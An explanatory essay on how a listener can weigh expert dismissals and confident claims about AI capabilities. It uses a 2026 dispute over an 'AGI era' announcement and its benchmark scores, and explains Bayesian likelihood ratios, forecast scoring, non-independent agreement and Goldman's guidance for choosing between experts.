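# Expert dismissals, credentials and disagreement about what AI can do

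## What is at issue when an expert dismisses a claim about AI?

An expert dismisses a claim when they confidently say, often without a full argument, that it is false or not worth examining. Listeners who cannot check the claim themselves must then decide how much weight to give the dismissal. This happens frequently with AI because the systems change within months, few people have the means to test them properly, and equally qualified researchers contradict one another in public. Confident announcements that AI *can* do something raise the same problem.

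### The "AGI era" dispute

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra, a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore write, code and operate other software. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches humans in every area. He ended the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived.

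Several qualified people have rejected claims that AGI has arrived. In *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, rejected the claim in the same article for a different reason, arguing that nobody has a definition of AGI stable enough to judge Astra by. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg (2026), for *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI".

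Other researchers thought the announcement came years late. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AGI came with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* also reports the views of two pioneers of AGI research who disagree with him. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the whole internet before it could reason. Ben Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster.

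People at OpenAI also held different views. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reported that the launch materials contain no formal claim to AGI. Information Age noted that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Brockman soon made the claim less specific. In a later post, which Business Today quoted in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), he wrote that the new era was now beginning, and left readers to decide whether Astra, its predecessor or its successor marked the start.

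### Four things a dismissal can deny

Counting how many of these people took each side would be misleading, because they were not all answering the same question. Some were talking about what Astra does today, some about what AI will do later, some about what a technique can ever achieve, and some about what to call the result.

Claims about what a system does now are the easiest to check, because somebody can run the system. People usually check them with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems. The September dispute centred on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. It puts a system into small game-like worlds without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Human testers can solve all of these worlds. Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

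Both numbers are correct, but they come from different "harnesses", the software that connects the model to the game. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes that it wrote down. The other harness preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long sessions, using features that OpenAI had designed for the purpose. Many outlets then compared Astra's 99.9% from this second harness with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model had scored in the standard one. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this mistake itself, and gave the fair comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%. So even the claim "Astra can't reliably solve these games" is roughly right or badly wrong depending on the harness, which most denials don't mention.

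Walsh risks less by staking his hat than it seems. He is right if Astra fails a single trivial task that an eight-year-old can do, and proving him wrong would mean testing Astra on every such task. A denial that names a specific task and its conditions is much easier to prove wrong.

Forecasts can also be checked, but only when their date comes, and only if the forecaster said what would count as being right. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, believes that AGI is possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026). If 2031 passes without AGI, he can still say that it was possible. Careful forecasts can be hard to judge too. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports a January prediction that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Its author later decided that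 the prediction had clearly failed, but on a closer look found the result more ambiguous.

Before launching its benchmark, ARC Prize's staff expected AI systems to need substantially more moves than people, even in games the systems solved. They tested about 500 members of the public to get a human baseline. Astra, in the more generous harness, used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. The staff had designed the test themselves, and they acknowledged in their write-up that their prediction was wrong.

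A third kind of claim is that a method can never reach a certain goal. Yann LeCun, whose work on neural networks is part of the foundation of modern AI, told an audience in Paris on 16 September that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as reported in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). The passage of time can't confirm this claim, because each year without success is also consistent with the view that success takes longer. A success would refute it, but only if everybody agreed that the goal had been reached and that the system was still an LLM.

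The second condition could cause trouble. ARC Prize saw Astra write down the rules of unfamiliar games in a compact code of its own and plan from them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the finding "*extraordinarily* vindicating". People can therefore cite the same finding as evidence that LLMs got further than the critics allowed or that the critics were right about what LLMs lacked.

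In the meantime, a listener can examine the expert's premises. LeCun gave some of his in a February speech covered in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. He said that all public internet text comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what a child takes in through the eyes in four years, so training on text alone cannot produce human-level intelligence. Even if sound, that argument does not apply to a system that also learns from images or from its own actions. He also said that LLMs cannot predict the consequences of actions. Astra's results are evidence against that claim as an unqualified statement, since planning moves in an unfamiliar game requires such predictions. They are much weaker evidence about the continuous, noisy physical world that LeCun mostly has in mind, because the games are small and fully deterministic.

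Then there are interpretive claims, about what a performance amounts to: understanding, reasoning, general intelligence. Most of the September quarrel was of this sort. Everybody had the same scores. What they lacked was a shared meaning for the word:

- OpenAI's charter has AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.
- ARC Prize means the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra's result a major milestone and said that it was not claiming AGI.
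- Huang, in March, meant an AI able to create a billion-dollar company. Roytburg points out that his September post did not mention that test.
- Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, insist on robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, and hold that success on individual tasks, however impressive, is not enough to show it.

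No experiment settles which of these meanings is right, but the parties can make an interpretive claim checkable by agreeing beforehand on what would count. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, made a bet on ten tasks at the end of that year, and on the day of Astra's launch Marcus knew of no AI that had managed any of them. Roytburg lists some of the abilities that the two men ascribe to a well-educated adult: laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours, and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. Very few well-educated adults could do the last, which shows how much discretion there is in choosing the items. The agreement also binds only Marcus and Brundage. Agüera y Arcas has no reason to accept it, because he thinks that generality and the *level* of intelligence are separate dimensions.

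Real statements often mix these kinds of claim. Brockman said that when people look back in a couple of years and ask when AGI arrived, they may well settle on Astra. That is a forecast about how other people will interpret Astra. Dismissals most often go wrong when they move from one kind of claim to another. "This isn't real intelligence" is an interpretive claim, and it doesn't justify concluding that the system will fail at a particular task.

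### Experts and credentials

An expert has much more knowledge or skill in a particular field than most people. Halperin, for example, is an expert on what interest rates imply about expected growth. That is a serious way to assess whether investors believe in transformative AI, but it is different from knowing how to test a language model. A credential is a public sign of expertise, such as a degree, a position, a prize or a list of publications. Outsiders mostly see credentials, which some experts lack and some non-experts have.

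Srinivasa Ramanujan had expertise without credentials. In January 1913, while working as a clerk in Madras with no degree, he posted pages of theorems to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy, who saw that the work was first-rate. By the usual account, two other Cambridge mathematicians had already sent his papers back without comment.

The September dispute included the opposite case. After Huang announced AGI, the head of a cryptocurrency firm called him the "most credible referee". Huang's job is excellent evidence that he understands chips and the business of selling them, but it is hardly evidence that he can measure intelligence, which is the skill needed to judge the claim. Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial reason to make the announcement, since he sells the chips.

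### Why nobody can do without experts

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) that nobody, scientists included, can ignore authority and look only at the evidence. His best-known example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. None of them had the skills to carry out the whole experiment, so each had to accept much of it on the word of the others. Hardwig then considered a person who has good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons for a belief. He argued that either this person can rationally hold the belief without possessing the evidence, or almost nobody rationally believes the results of modern science. He took the first option, and concluded that a layperson is sometimes more rational for declining to think a question through alone.

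AI researchers are in the same position. ARC Prize and Marcus both judged Astra partly on somebody else's word. ARC Prize tested it without being able to see its reasoning, and Marcus complained that outsiders did not know how the system worked and that enthusiasts had got early access while sceptics had not.

An expert's word can be good evidence for a claim, but it is not proof, because experts make mistakes. Logic textbooks list the appeal to authority among the fallacies, and it does fail when offered as proof. But if a structural engineer is more likely to call a bridge unsafe when it is unsafe than when it is sound, then hearing her say so should raise anyone's estimate that it is unsafe. The same reasoning applies to an AI researcher's denial, provided that the researcher is more likely to deny a claim when it is false than when it is true. Whether that is so is an empirical question,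 and it becomes pressing when experts disagree and the listener has to choose between them.

### Putting numbers on confidence

Checking an expert's prediction takes a record of what the person said, how sure they were, and what happened. Walsh staked a hat and Marcus wrote that he "suspects" Astra will struggle with open-ended real-world tasks, but neither gave a number. Even a number may not help if it isn't a probability. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) quotes Brockman as saying earlier that year that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI. He was describing how much of the distance he thought AI had covered, so the figure can't be scored against an outcome.

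Forecasts given as probabilities can be judged on calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. Of the things a well-calibrated person calls 90% likely, about 90% happen. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that turn out true than to things that turn out false. The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the thing happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. A 5% forecast scores (1 − 0.05)² = 0.9025 if the thing happens, close to the worst possible score of 1, and 0.0025 if it does not.

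Suppose three people assess ten claims that AI will do some task by the end of the year, and three of the claims come true.

| Forecaster | Probability given to the three that happened | Probability given to the seven that did not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses everything | 5% | 5% | 0.2725 |
| Knows only the usual rate | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Can tell the claims apart | 80% | 10% | 0.019 |

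The person in the middle row is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. The person in the bottom row discriminates perfectly and is, if anything, slightly underconfident. The dismisser leaned the right way on seven of the ten claims but still scored worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by answering 50% to everything. If only two of the ten had come true, the dismisser would have scored 0.1825, well below 0.25 and therefore better. Someone who doubts every claim will score well or badly depending on how often such claims come true, and may have no special insight in either case.

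Researchers also use scores like these to identify *superforecasters*, people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Superforecasters usually have no special training in the subject they forecast, which makes them a useful comparison for specialists. But researchers can score only claims that come with a probability and a way to tell who was right. They can't give a Brier score to someone who says only that LLMs are a dead end, or that a system does not really understand.

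## How much should a confident dismissal change a listener's mind?

A listener can work out how strong a piece of evidence a dismissal is with Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how new information should change a probability. The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Then:

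odds after the dismissal = odds before the dismissal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the critic would dismiss the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the critic would dismiss it if it were false. If the ratio is 1, the dismissal shouldn't change the listener's confidence in the claim. The closer the ratio is to 0, the more her confidence should fall.

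The listener has to estimate both of these probabilities herself. Lund and Iyer, statisticians at the US standards institute NIST, make this point about forensic science in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024). Experts often tell a court how strong a piece of evidence is and leave jurors to multiply their own odds by the expert's figure, which Lund and Iyer think is a misuse of Bayes' rule. The juror has learned that the expert *said* something, and she has to ask how often this expert says it when the disputed claim is true and when it is false. Likewise, someone who hears a researcher say "AI can't do that" has learned a fact about the researcher, and how much she has also learned about AI depends on how often the researcher says this when AI can do the task and when it can't.

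### Two critics

Take the claim that an AI system can now do some difficult task, and suppose that 5% of claims like it turn out to be true. Critic A dismisses 95% of the false claims and 60% of the true ones. Critic B also dismisses 95% of the false claims, but only 10% of the true ones. Here is how they would do on 2,000 such claims, of which 100 are true, next to a third person who dismisses everything. (All three are imaginary.)

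| | Critic A | Critic B | Dismisses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissals of the 100 true claims | 60 | 10 | 100 |
| Dismissals of the 1,900 false claims | 1,805 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Share of dismissals that are right | 97% | 99% | 95% |
| Likelihood ratio of a dismissal | 0.63 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Listener's probability afterwards, starting from 5% | 3.2% | 0.6% | 5% |
| Listener's probability afterwards, starting from 40% | 30% | 7% | 40% |

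A's ratio is 0.60 divided by 0.95, or about 0.63. Multiplying odds of 1 to 19 by 0.63 gives odds of about 0.033, or a probability of 3.2%. B's ratio is 0.10 divided by 0.95, which lowers the listener's probability to 0.6%.

A is right in 97% of his dismissals. But the listener could have been right 95% of the time by assuming that every such claim is false, so A's dismissal changes her estimate by less than two percentage points. B's 99% looks only slightly better than A's 97%, but a claim that B has dismissed is about six times less likely to be true than one that A has dismissed.

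The gap is easier to see when the claim was plausible to begin with. Suppose the listener starts out thinking the claim has a 40% chance of being true, perhaps because similar systems have recently done similar tasks. A's dismissal then takes her to 30% and B's to 7%. Only 70% of A's dismissals are right at this starting point, so if he still expects to be right 97% of the time, he is badly overconfident, even though he tells true claims from false ones just as well as before.

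This assumes that the critics' rates are the same for both kinds of claim, and they may not be. B might recognise most ordinary true claims and still reject nearly every true claim that overturns something he was taught. For those claims his ratio is close to 1, and his excellent record on ordinary claims doesn't help the listener judge them.

She can't tell whether she is listening to A or B from a long list of nonsense the critic has debunked, because both dismiss the same number of false claims. They differ only in how many true claims they dismiss. If a critic has assessed 200 claims, about ten will have been true, of which A will have dismissed about six and B about one. Ten cases is little evidence to judge by, so even after a long career it may be unclear which kind of critic somebody is.

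Both critics are more informative when they don't dismiss a claim, which is rare. Of the 135 claims that A doesn't dismiss, 40 are true, so when he doesn't dismiss one, the listener should raise her probability that it is true from 5% to 30%. For B, she should raise it to 49%. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay on reasoning with probabilities, explains why the larger change has to be upward. Before a listener hears the evidence, she can't expect it to raise or lower her probability on average. If she is nearly sure that a critic will dismiss a claim, the dismissal can lower her probability only a little, and a large but unlikely rise has to balance that small, likely fall.

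### The person who dismisses everything

Someone who dismisses every claim has a likelihood ratio of 1. He is right 95% of the time in the example, but a listener who already knows that 95% of such claims are false learns nothing from his dismissals. If letting a claim through counts as accepting it, he gets more verdicts right than either critic, with 1,900 of the 2,000 against 1,895 for B and 1,845 for A.

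In "Heuristics That Almost Always Work" (2022), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes a futurist who responds to every announcement of a revolutionary technology by saying that it will change nothing. The futurist gets the best forecasting score of anyone, but Alexander objects that a rock with the same message carved into it would have done as well. In another story, a queen keeps advisers to watch a volcano. She punishes the honest ones for their occasional false alarms and promotes those who always say that there will be no eruption. After some centuries, all of the advisers are of the second kind. If false alarms are common and real eruptions are very rare, an institution can select for constant dismissal without anybody intending it.

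*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast, in the spring of 1884, whether there would be tornadoes in each of 18 districts in the next several hours. He reported that more than 95% of his forecasts were correct, and the figure for all 2,803 of them was 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert replied that anyone could have scored 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time.

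Finley's forecasts were still useful. He warned of a tornado on 28 of the 51 occasions when one occurred, and gave 72 false warnings in the 2,752 cases when none did. By these counts, a warning from him had a likelihood ratio of about 21 and should have raised a listener's probability of a tornado from 1.8% to 28%. When he said "no tornado", the ratio was 0.46, and the probability should have fallen to 0.9%. His dismissals were therefore better evidence than critic A's, but much weaker than critic B's.

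A forecaster can raise his share of correct forecasts by making his forecasts worse. *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) considers what would have happened if Finley had tossed a coin before each tornado warning and issued the warning only on heads. On Stephenson's figures, he would have caught about 14 tornadoes instead of 28, but his share of correct forecasts would have risen to 97.4%. His "no tornado" forecasts would also have given listeners less reason to relax, because the ratio for those forecasts would have risen from 0.46 to about 0.74.

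The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a better score within months of Finley's report. He took the share of tornadoes that Finley had warned about and subtracted the share of tornado-free cases in which Finley had given a warning. Finley gets 0.52 on this measure, and someone who always says "no tornado" gets 0. For critics, the equivalent score is the share of true claims they don't dismiss minus the share of false claims they don't dismiss. B gets 0.85, A gets 0.35 and the person who dismisses everything gets 0, which is the ranking a listener should care about.

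### When nobody has counted

Listeners seldom have counts like Finley's for an AI researcher, but forensic scientists have them for some fingerprint examiners, whom researchers have tested on prints of known origin. In the fingerprint study that Lund and Iyer use, examiners declared an "exclusion", meaning that two prints came from different fingers, for 88.7% of the pairs from different fingers and 7.5% of the pairs from the same finger. The likelihood ratio is about 0.08, so a fingerprint examiner's denial is slightly better evidence than critic B's.

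Lund and Iyer then ask what an imaginary juror should do before she has seen any such results. She assumes only that the examiner has some ability to tell matching prints from non-matching ones, and is otherwise open-minded about his error rates. When he declares a match, she should multiply her odds by 4. After she has seen how examiners did on about 10,000 test comparisons, the same declaration should lead her to multiply them by 358. Lund and Iyer wrote in an earlier paper, *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022), that great uncertainty about what an expert tends to conclude will severely limit the value of even the most strongly worded opinion.

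If a listener can't tell whether she is hearing A or B and thinks the two are equally likely, she should put the chance that this speaker would dismiss a true claim at 35%, halfway between 60% and 10%. After the dismissal, the probability she gives the claim falls from 5% to 1.9%. On these figures, an unknown critic's strong opinion deserves some weight, but only about as much as a mixture of good and poor critics would deserve.

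The tests also showed that the wording of an expert's answer can be a poor guide to its strength as evidence. When firearms examiners compare two cartridge cases and answer "inconclusive", they seem to mean that the evidence favors neither conclusion. But in a study that Lund and Iyer discuss, examiners gave this answer for 1% of the pairs fired from the same gun and 33.7% of the pairs fired from different guns. "Inconclusive" therefore has a ratio of about 1/33, which makes it stronger evidence of different guns than B's flat dismissal is of a false claim. Some laboratories restrict when an examiner may rule a gun out, which could partly explain why the answer was so common for different guns. Similarly, a researcher who nearly always predicts success and now says "I'm not sure about this one" may give a listener more reason to doubt than a habitual critic who says "never".

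### What confidence adds

A critic's stated confidence is evidence, just as the dismissal is, because "I doubt it" and "that's impossible" each have their own likelihood ratio. Suppose B calls 60% of false claims impossible and merely doubts another 35%, while he calls 1% of true claims impossible and doubts 9%. He dismisses 95% of false claims and 10% of true ones, as before. But "impossible" has a ratio of 1/60 and lowers the listener's probability from 5% to below 0.1%, while "I doubt it" has a ratio of about 1/4 and lowers it only to 1.3%. B's confidence is useful because he calls true claims impossible much less often than false ones.

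If B called everything he dismissed "impossible", the word would add no information to the dismissal, and the listener should end up at 0.6% however confident B sounded. The same is true of a critic who chooses between "impossible" and "I doubt it" according to his mood or the size of the audience. A critic's confidence is informative only if he tends to be more confident when he is right than when he is wrong. How closely real experts' confidence matches their accuracy has to be measured, and it differs between fields.

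A listener can give a dismissal too much weight even when the critic is well calibrated. Critic A's dismissals are right 97% of the time when 5% of claims are true, so he could say "I'm 97% sure that this is false" about every claim he dismisses and be perfectly calibrated. But most of his confidence comes from the fact that such claims are usually false, which the listener already knew. If she treats his 97% as new evidence and adds it to her own 95% confidence that the claim is false, she counts that fact twice.

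The same reasoning applies to confident announcements that a system *can* do something. Suppose an enthusiast announces 90% of real successes and 60% of supposed successes that turn out to be false. The ratio of these rates is 1.5, so his announcement should raise a listener's estimate from 5% to about 7%. If he announced only 5% of the false ones, the ratio would be 18 and her estimate should rise to 49%. An announcement from someone who is always enthusiastic should not change her estimate at all, and the same is true of a dismissal from someone who is always sceptical.

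### When several critics agree

Dismissals from five independent critics like A lower the listener's probability that the claim is true from 5% to about 0.5%. All five would dismiss a true claim with probability 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8%, and a false one with probability about 77%. The combined ratio is roughly 0.10, so five rather poor critics together should change the listener's mind about as much as B does alone.

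Suppose that only the first critic has thought about the claim and that the other four repeat his argument. They will agree with him whether the claim is true or false, so each of them has a ratio of 1 and the listener should stay at 3.2%. If each of the four instead copies the first critic half of the time and otherwise thinks for himself, she should end up at about 1.5%.

"Independent" here means that once we know whether a claim is true or false, learning that one critic has dismissed it doesn't change the probability that the next one will. Critics who have never met can fail this condition. If they all learned from the same textbook, a mistake in it will tend to make them dismiss the same true claims.

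Goldman's *Experts* (2001), a philosophical paper on how novices can choose between authorities, describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice who finds that a thousand of them agree with the guru learns nothing more about whether he is right. Goldman says the same about rumours that people pass on without checking. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that the general principle behind these examples is not always true, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption.

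A person who does no research of his own can still add evidence. Suppose a colleague hears A's dismissal and repeats it 95% of the time when A is right but only 70% of the time when A is wrong, because he sometimes notices a problem and keeps quiet. His agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 0.74, which lowers the listener's probability that A is wrong from 3.2% to 2.4%. A follower's agreement is worthless as evidence when he would repeat a mistaken dismissal just as readily as a correct one, as Goldman's slavish disciples would but competent colleagues might not.

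Without help, people are bad at distinguishing agreement among several experts from one expert's repeated opinion. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) asked 240 adults to read made-up news articles about whether Japan's economy would continue to improve. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, and another read four that all cited the same expert. Both groups also read one pessimistic article. A third group read just one article on each side. On a 100-point scale, readers of the four-expert version were 15 points more confident in the optimistic view than the third group, and readers of the one-expert version were 13 points more confident. The two-point difference was not statistically significant.

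The readers could pick the sources out of a list afterwards, so they had noticed who the sources were. They might have assumed that journalists check their experts, in which case four journalists choosing the same expert would be some evidence in his favour. So the researchers repeated the experiment with student essays on a Swedish tax proposal, whose writers could not check anything, and the gap between the two versions was one point. The effect persisted even when participants had just said that agreement among independent sources was more believable. A reader who sees five articles quoting AI sceptics will probably feel as if she has heard from five people, even if all five articles draw on one interview.

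Experts may also agree because they all rely on the same general rule. Alexander imagines somebody who is 99.9% sure that a new invention won't change everything. This person consults several experts, who all say they have further evidence that it won't, and becomes 99.999% sure. But the experts were only using the rule that such inventions rarely change everything. The person's 99.9% was already based on that rule, so it should not have changed.

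Theory gives us a reason to expect some of this. In a model by the economist Catonini (2023), experts who care about their reputations have an incentive to report what everybody already thought. If nearly everybody doubts a claim, that means dismissing it. Experts who do this dismiss true claims more often, which moves their ratios towards 1.

Catonini finds that letting experts share what they know before they give advice makes them more informative when there is little doubt about the answer beforehand, and less informative when there is a lot. A plausible explanation is that a single expert with a slight hint that the consensus is wrong has little reason to disagree openly, but several who learn that they all have the same hint may be willing to say so. If that is right, a panel's joint verdict on a claim that looks very unlikely can be worth more than its members' separate verdicts, even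 though the members are no longer independent.

### When the listener knows the argument

The critic may also give reasons for dismissing the claim. In the December 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, argued that who the critic is should matter very little once the listener fully knows the argument.

In "Argument Screens Off Authority", Eliezer Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising assertion about rocks. A listener who knows nothing else can reasonably find the geologist far more believable. But if both then present equally good technical cases, with full references, the geologist has at most a small advantage, as long as the listener can follow the technical details. Credentials are useful mainly because they suggest that a good argument exists, and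 here the listener already has the argument.

Yudkowsky puts this as a chain of causes. The truth of a claim affects what evidence and arguments exist, and those in turn affect what experts believe. A listener who sees only the last link, the expert's belief, has to reason backwards to the argument and from there to the truth. If she can see the middle link, the last one tells her nothing more. Another of his examples is a sprinkler that runs for part of each night. Learning that it is night makes it more likely that the path is slippery, but to someone who already knows that the sprinkler is on, the hour makes no difference. In symbols:

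P(claim is true | argument and expert's opinion) = P(claim is true | argument)

Suppose that among claims with exactly the same argument for or against them, a critic is just as likely to dismiss the true ones as the false ones. Statisticians call this conditional independence. The critic's dismissal then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives a listener who already knows the argument no further reason to change their mind.

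Suppose that B's bare dismissal has lowered the listener's probability for the claim from 5% to 0.6%. B then publishes his entire case, and she finds that it rests on a plain factual mistake about the system, one that he was equally likely to make whether the claim was true or false. If the condition holds, she should return to 5%. She shouldn't keep some of the reduction out of respect for B, because her respect was only a reason to think that his case was better than this.

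Assessing the arguments also makes it easier to deal with many critics. If five people rely on the same argument, the listener can assess it once and then ignore how many people make it. She has to assess five arguments only if each person makes a different one.

The condition is demanding, though, because "the argument" has to include everything the critic's opinion depends on. Suppose Yann LeCun dismissed a system that had learned from images as well as text, and gave only his argument about how little information text contains. That argument doesn't account for the images, but he has other reasons for doubting language models, so the gap would not justify ignoring his opinion altogether.

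Some of an expert's reasons may be impossible to write down. Goldman counts skill in applying knowledge to new questions as part of expertise, along with a stock of facts. An engineer who has watched a hundred impressive demonstrations fail may feel that something is wrong with the next one and be unable to say what. Suppose the published case for a claim would put a careful reader at 20%. Suppose also that the engineer, after reading cases of this strength, dismisses 80% of the false claims and 40% of the true ones. She is half as likely to dismiss a true claim as a false one, so her dismissal should move the reader from 20% to 11%. The argument does not screen off her authority here, because her opinion reflects evidence about the claim that the published argument leaves out.

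Yudkowsky accepts this. He says that good authorities are more likely to know of counterevidence that an argument leaves out, and that judging a step in an argument can take intuitions that a reader won't have without thirty years of experience. He would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote a standard book on the subject, than to the same statement from himself. But he notes that he found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books, and he thinks a stronger argument easily outweighs the small advantage of authority. That seems right for algebra, where a reader can check each step, but less obviously right for a forecast about AI, where much of the case consists of judgements about which past examples are relevant.

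The greater difficulty is that many listeners can't assess the argument at all. Goldman calls statements that an outsider can't check "esoteric". She may not know the vocabulary, or she may understand the statement but have no way to find out whether it is true. Even if she accepts all the premises, she may be unable to tell how strongly they support the conclusion. A listener in this position doesn't know the argument in the sense that screening off requires. She knows only that it sounded convincing, and she may be wrong to think she understood it.

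Suppose that 70% of true claims come with a case that sounds convincing to a listener, and so do 60% of false ones. A true claim is then only 7/6 as likely as a false one to come with a convincing case, so hearing such a case should raise her confidence in a claim from 5% to only 5.8%. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay about people who decline to be moved by clever arguments, defends something like this caution. Its author has never heard a coherent rebuttal of the argument that we are probably living in a computer simulation, but has also never met anyone who fully accepts that argument. If a person knows that skilled speakers can make nearly anything sound convincing to her, it's sensible for her not to change her mind each time one of them does.

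For her, the critic's authority counts almost as much after he has explained himself as it did before. If B dismisses the claim and its supporters then give her a case that sounds convincing, her estimate should rise from 0.6% to about 0.65%, assuming that how the case sounds to her is unrelated to B's verdict. She would learn much more from finding out whether the critic really is a B.

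## How can someone without the training choose between experts?

Yann LeCun thinks that large language models will not lead to human-like intelligence, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks that they amounted to general intelligence from the start. Both have had long careers in machine learning. A listener without that background can't check most of what either says, so she needs another way to decide how far to trust each one.

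Alvin Goldman's *Experts* calls this the novice/two-expert problem. The novice has no opinion about the subject that she trusts enough to use in choosing between the experts. Scientists can assess each other more easily, because they can start by checking whether a colleague is right about things they already know. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

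In Goldman's strong sense, an expert has an unusually large stock of true beliefs about a field's main questions and the skill to answer new ones. In a weaker sense, an expert only has to know the evidence and how leading researchers interpret it. LeCun and Agüera y Arcas are both experts in the weak sense. But if they mean the same thing by intelligence, at least one of them is badly wrong about where language models lead, and he isn't an expert in the strong sense on that question.

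John Hardwig thought that a layperson's trust in an expert has to be blind. Goldman is more hopeful. He thinks that even if a novice doesn't have either expert's reasons, she can have her own reasons to believe that one expert has the better case. He suggests looking for such reasons in the arguments the two exchange, the number of experts on each side, other experts' appraisals, and the two experts' interests and track records.

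### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A novice who can't judge two experts' arguments can still see whether each expert answers the other. Suppose one expert answers all the evidence the other offers, but the other never answers the first expert's evidence. Goldman thinks the novice may take this as a sign that the first expert knows more, even if the novice can't tell whether the answers are correct. He is warier of speed and fluency, because someone who replies at once may have thought the objection through years ago or may just be a practised debater.

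Much of the September dispute took place in separate interviews and posts, where participants didn't have to answer each other. But a listener without training can still check whether a speaker addresses specific objections. When LeCun argues from how little information text contains, the listener can notice whether he deals with systems that also learn from images. Similarly, an enthusiast who quotes Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 should explain its much lower score in the standard set-up.

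Counting experts works best when nearly all of them agree and they didn't simply copy each other. More often the split is closer to even, and then a novice learns little from the count, because the smaller group may be more reliable. Goldman wouldn't tell a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists. In AI the result also depends on whom one counts. The majority view could differ among researchers who train models, people who test them and cognitive scientists, and the novice has no neutral way to decide which of them to include.

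Credentials are also a kind of agreement, since established members of a field certify that the holder has mastered its methods and accepts its basic facts. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the people who award it. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had many credentials but doubtful expertise. American courts have also become less willing to rely on a field's own judgment. Under a 1923 ruling, scientific testimony was judged by whether its method was generally accepted in its field. In 1993 the Supreme Court made general acceptance one consideration among several.

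AI credentials mostly show that somebody can build systems or publish research about them. No degree or licence certifies that a person can tell what a given model can do, let alone predict what next year's models will do. Credentials also help little in choosing between LeCun and Agüera y Arcas, because both have excellent ones.

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to check. Goldman cites a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose to sponsor analyses of their most promising drugs, so the difference doesn't prove that the money changed anybody's mind. But a reader who knows only who paid should still be less impressed by a favourable result funded by a company than by one funded by a non-profit.

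If all a novice knows about two experts is that only one has a reason to distort the truth, she should trust the other. In AI disputes, both sides often have something at stake. Jensen Huang sells chips, and a long-standing critic has a reputation as a critic to protect. Comparing two members of a field also won't reveal a bias they share. Goldman gives the example of a research community that habitually overstates its results to outsiders to attract funding.

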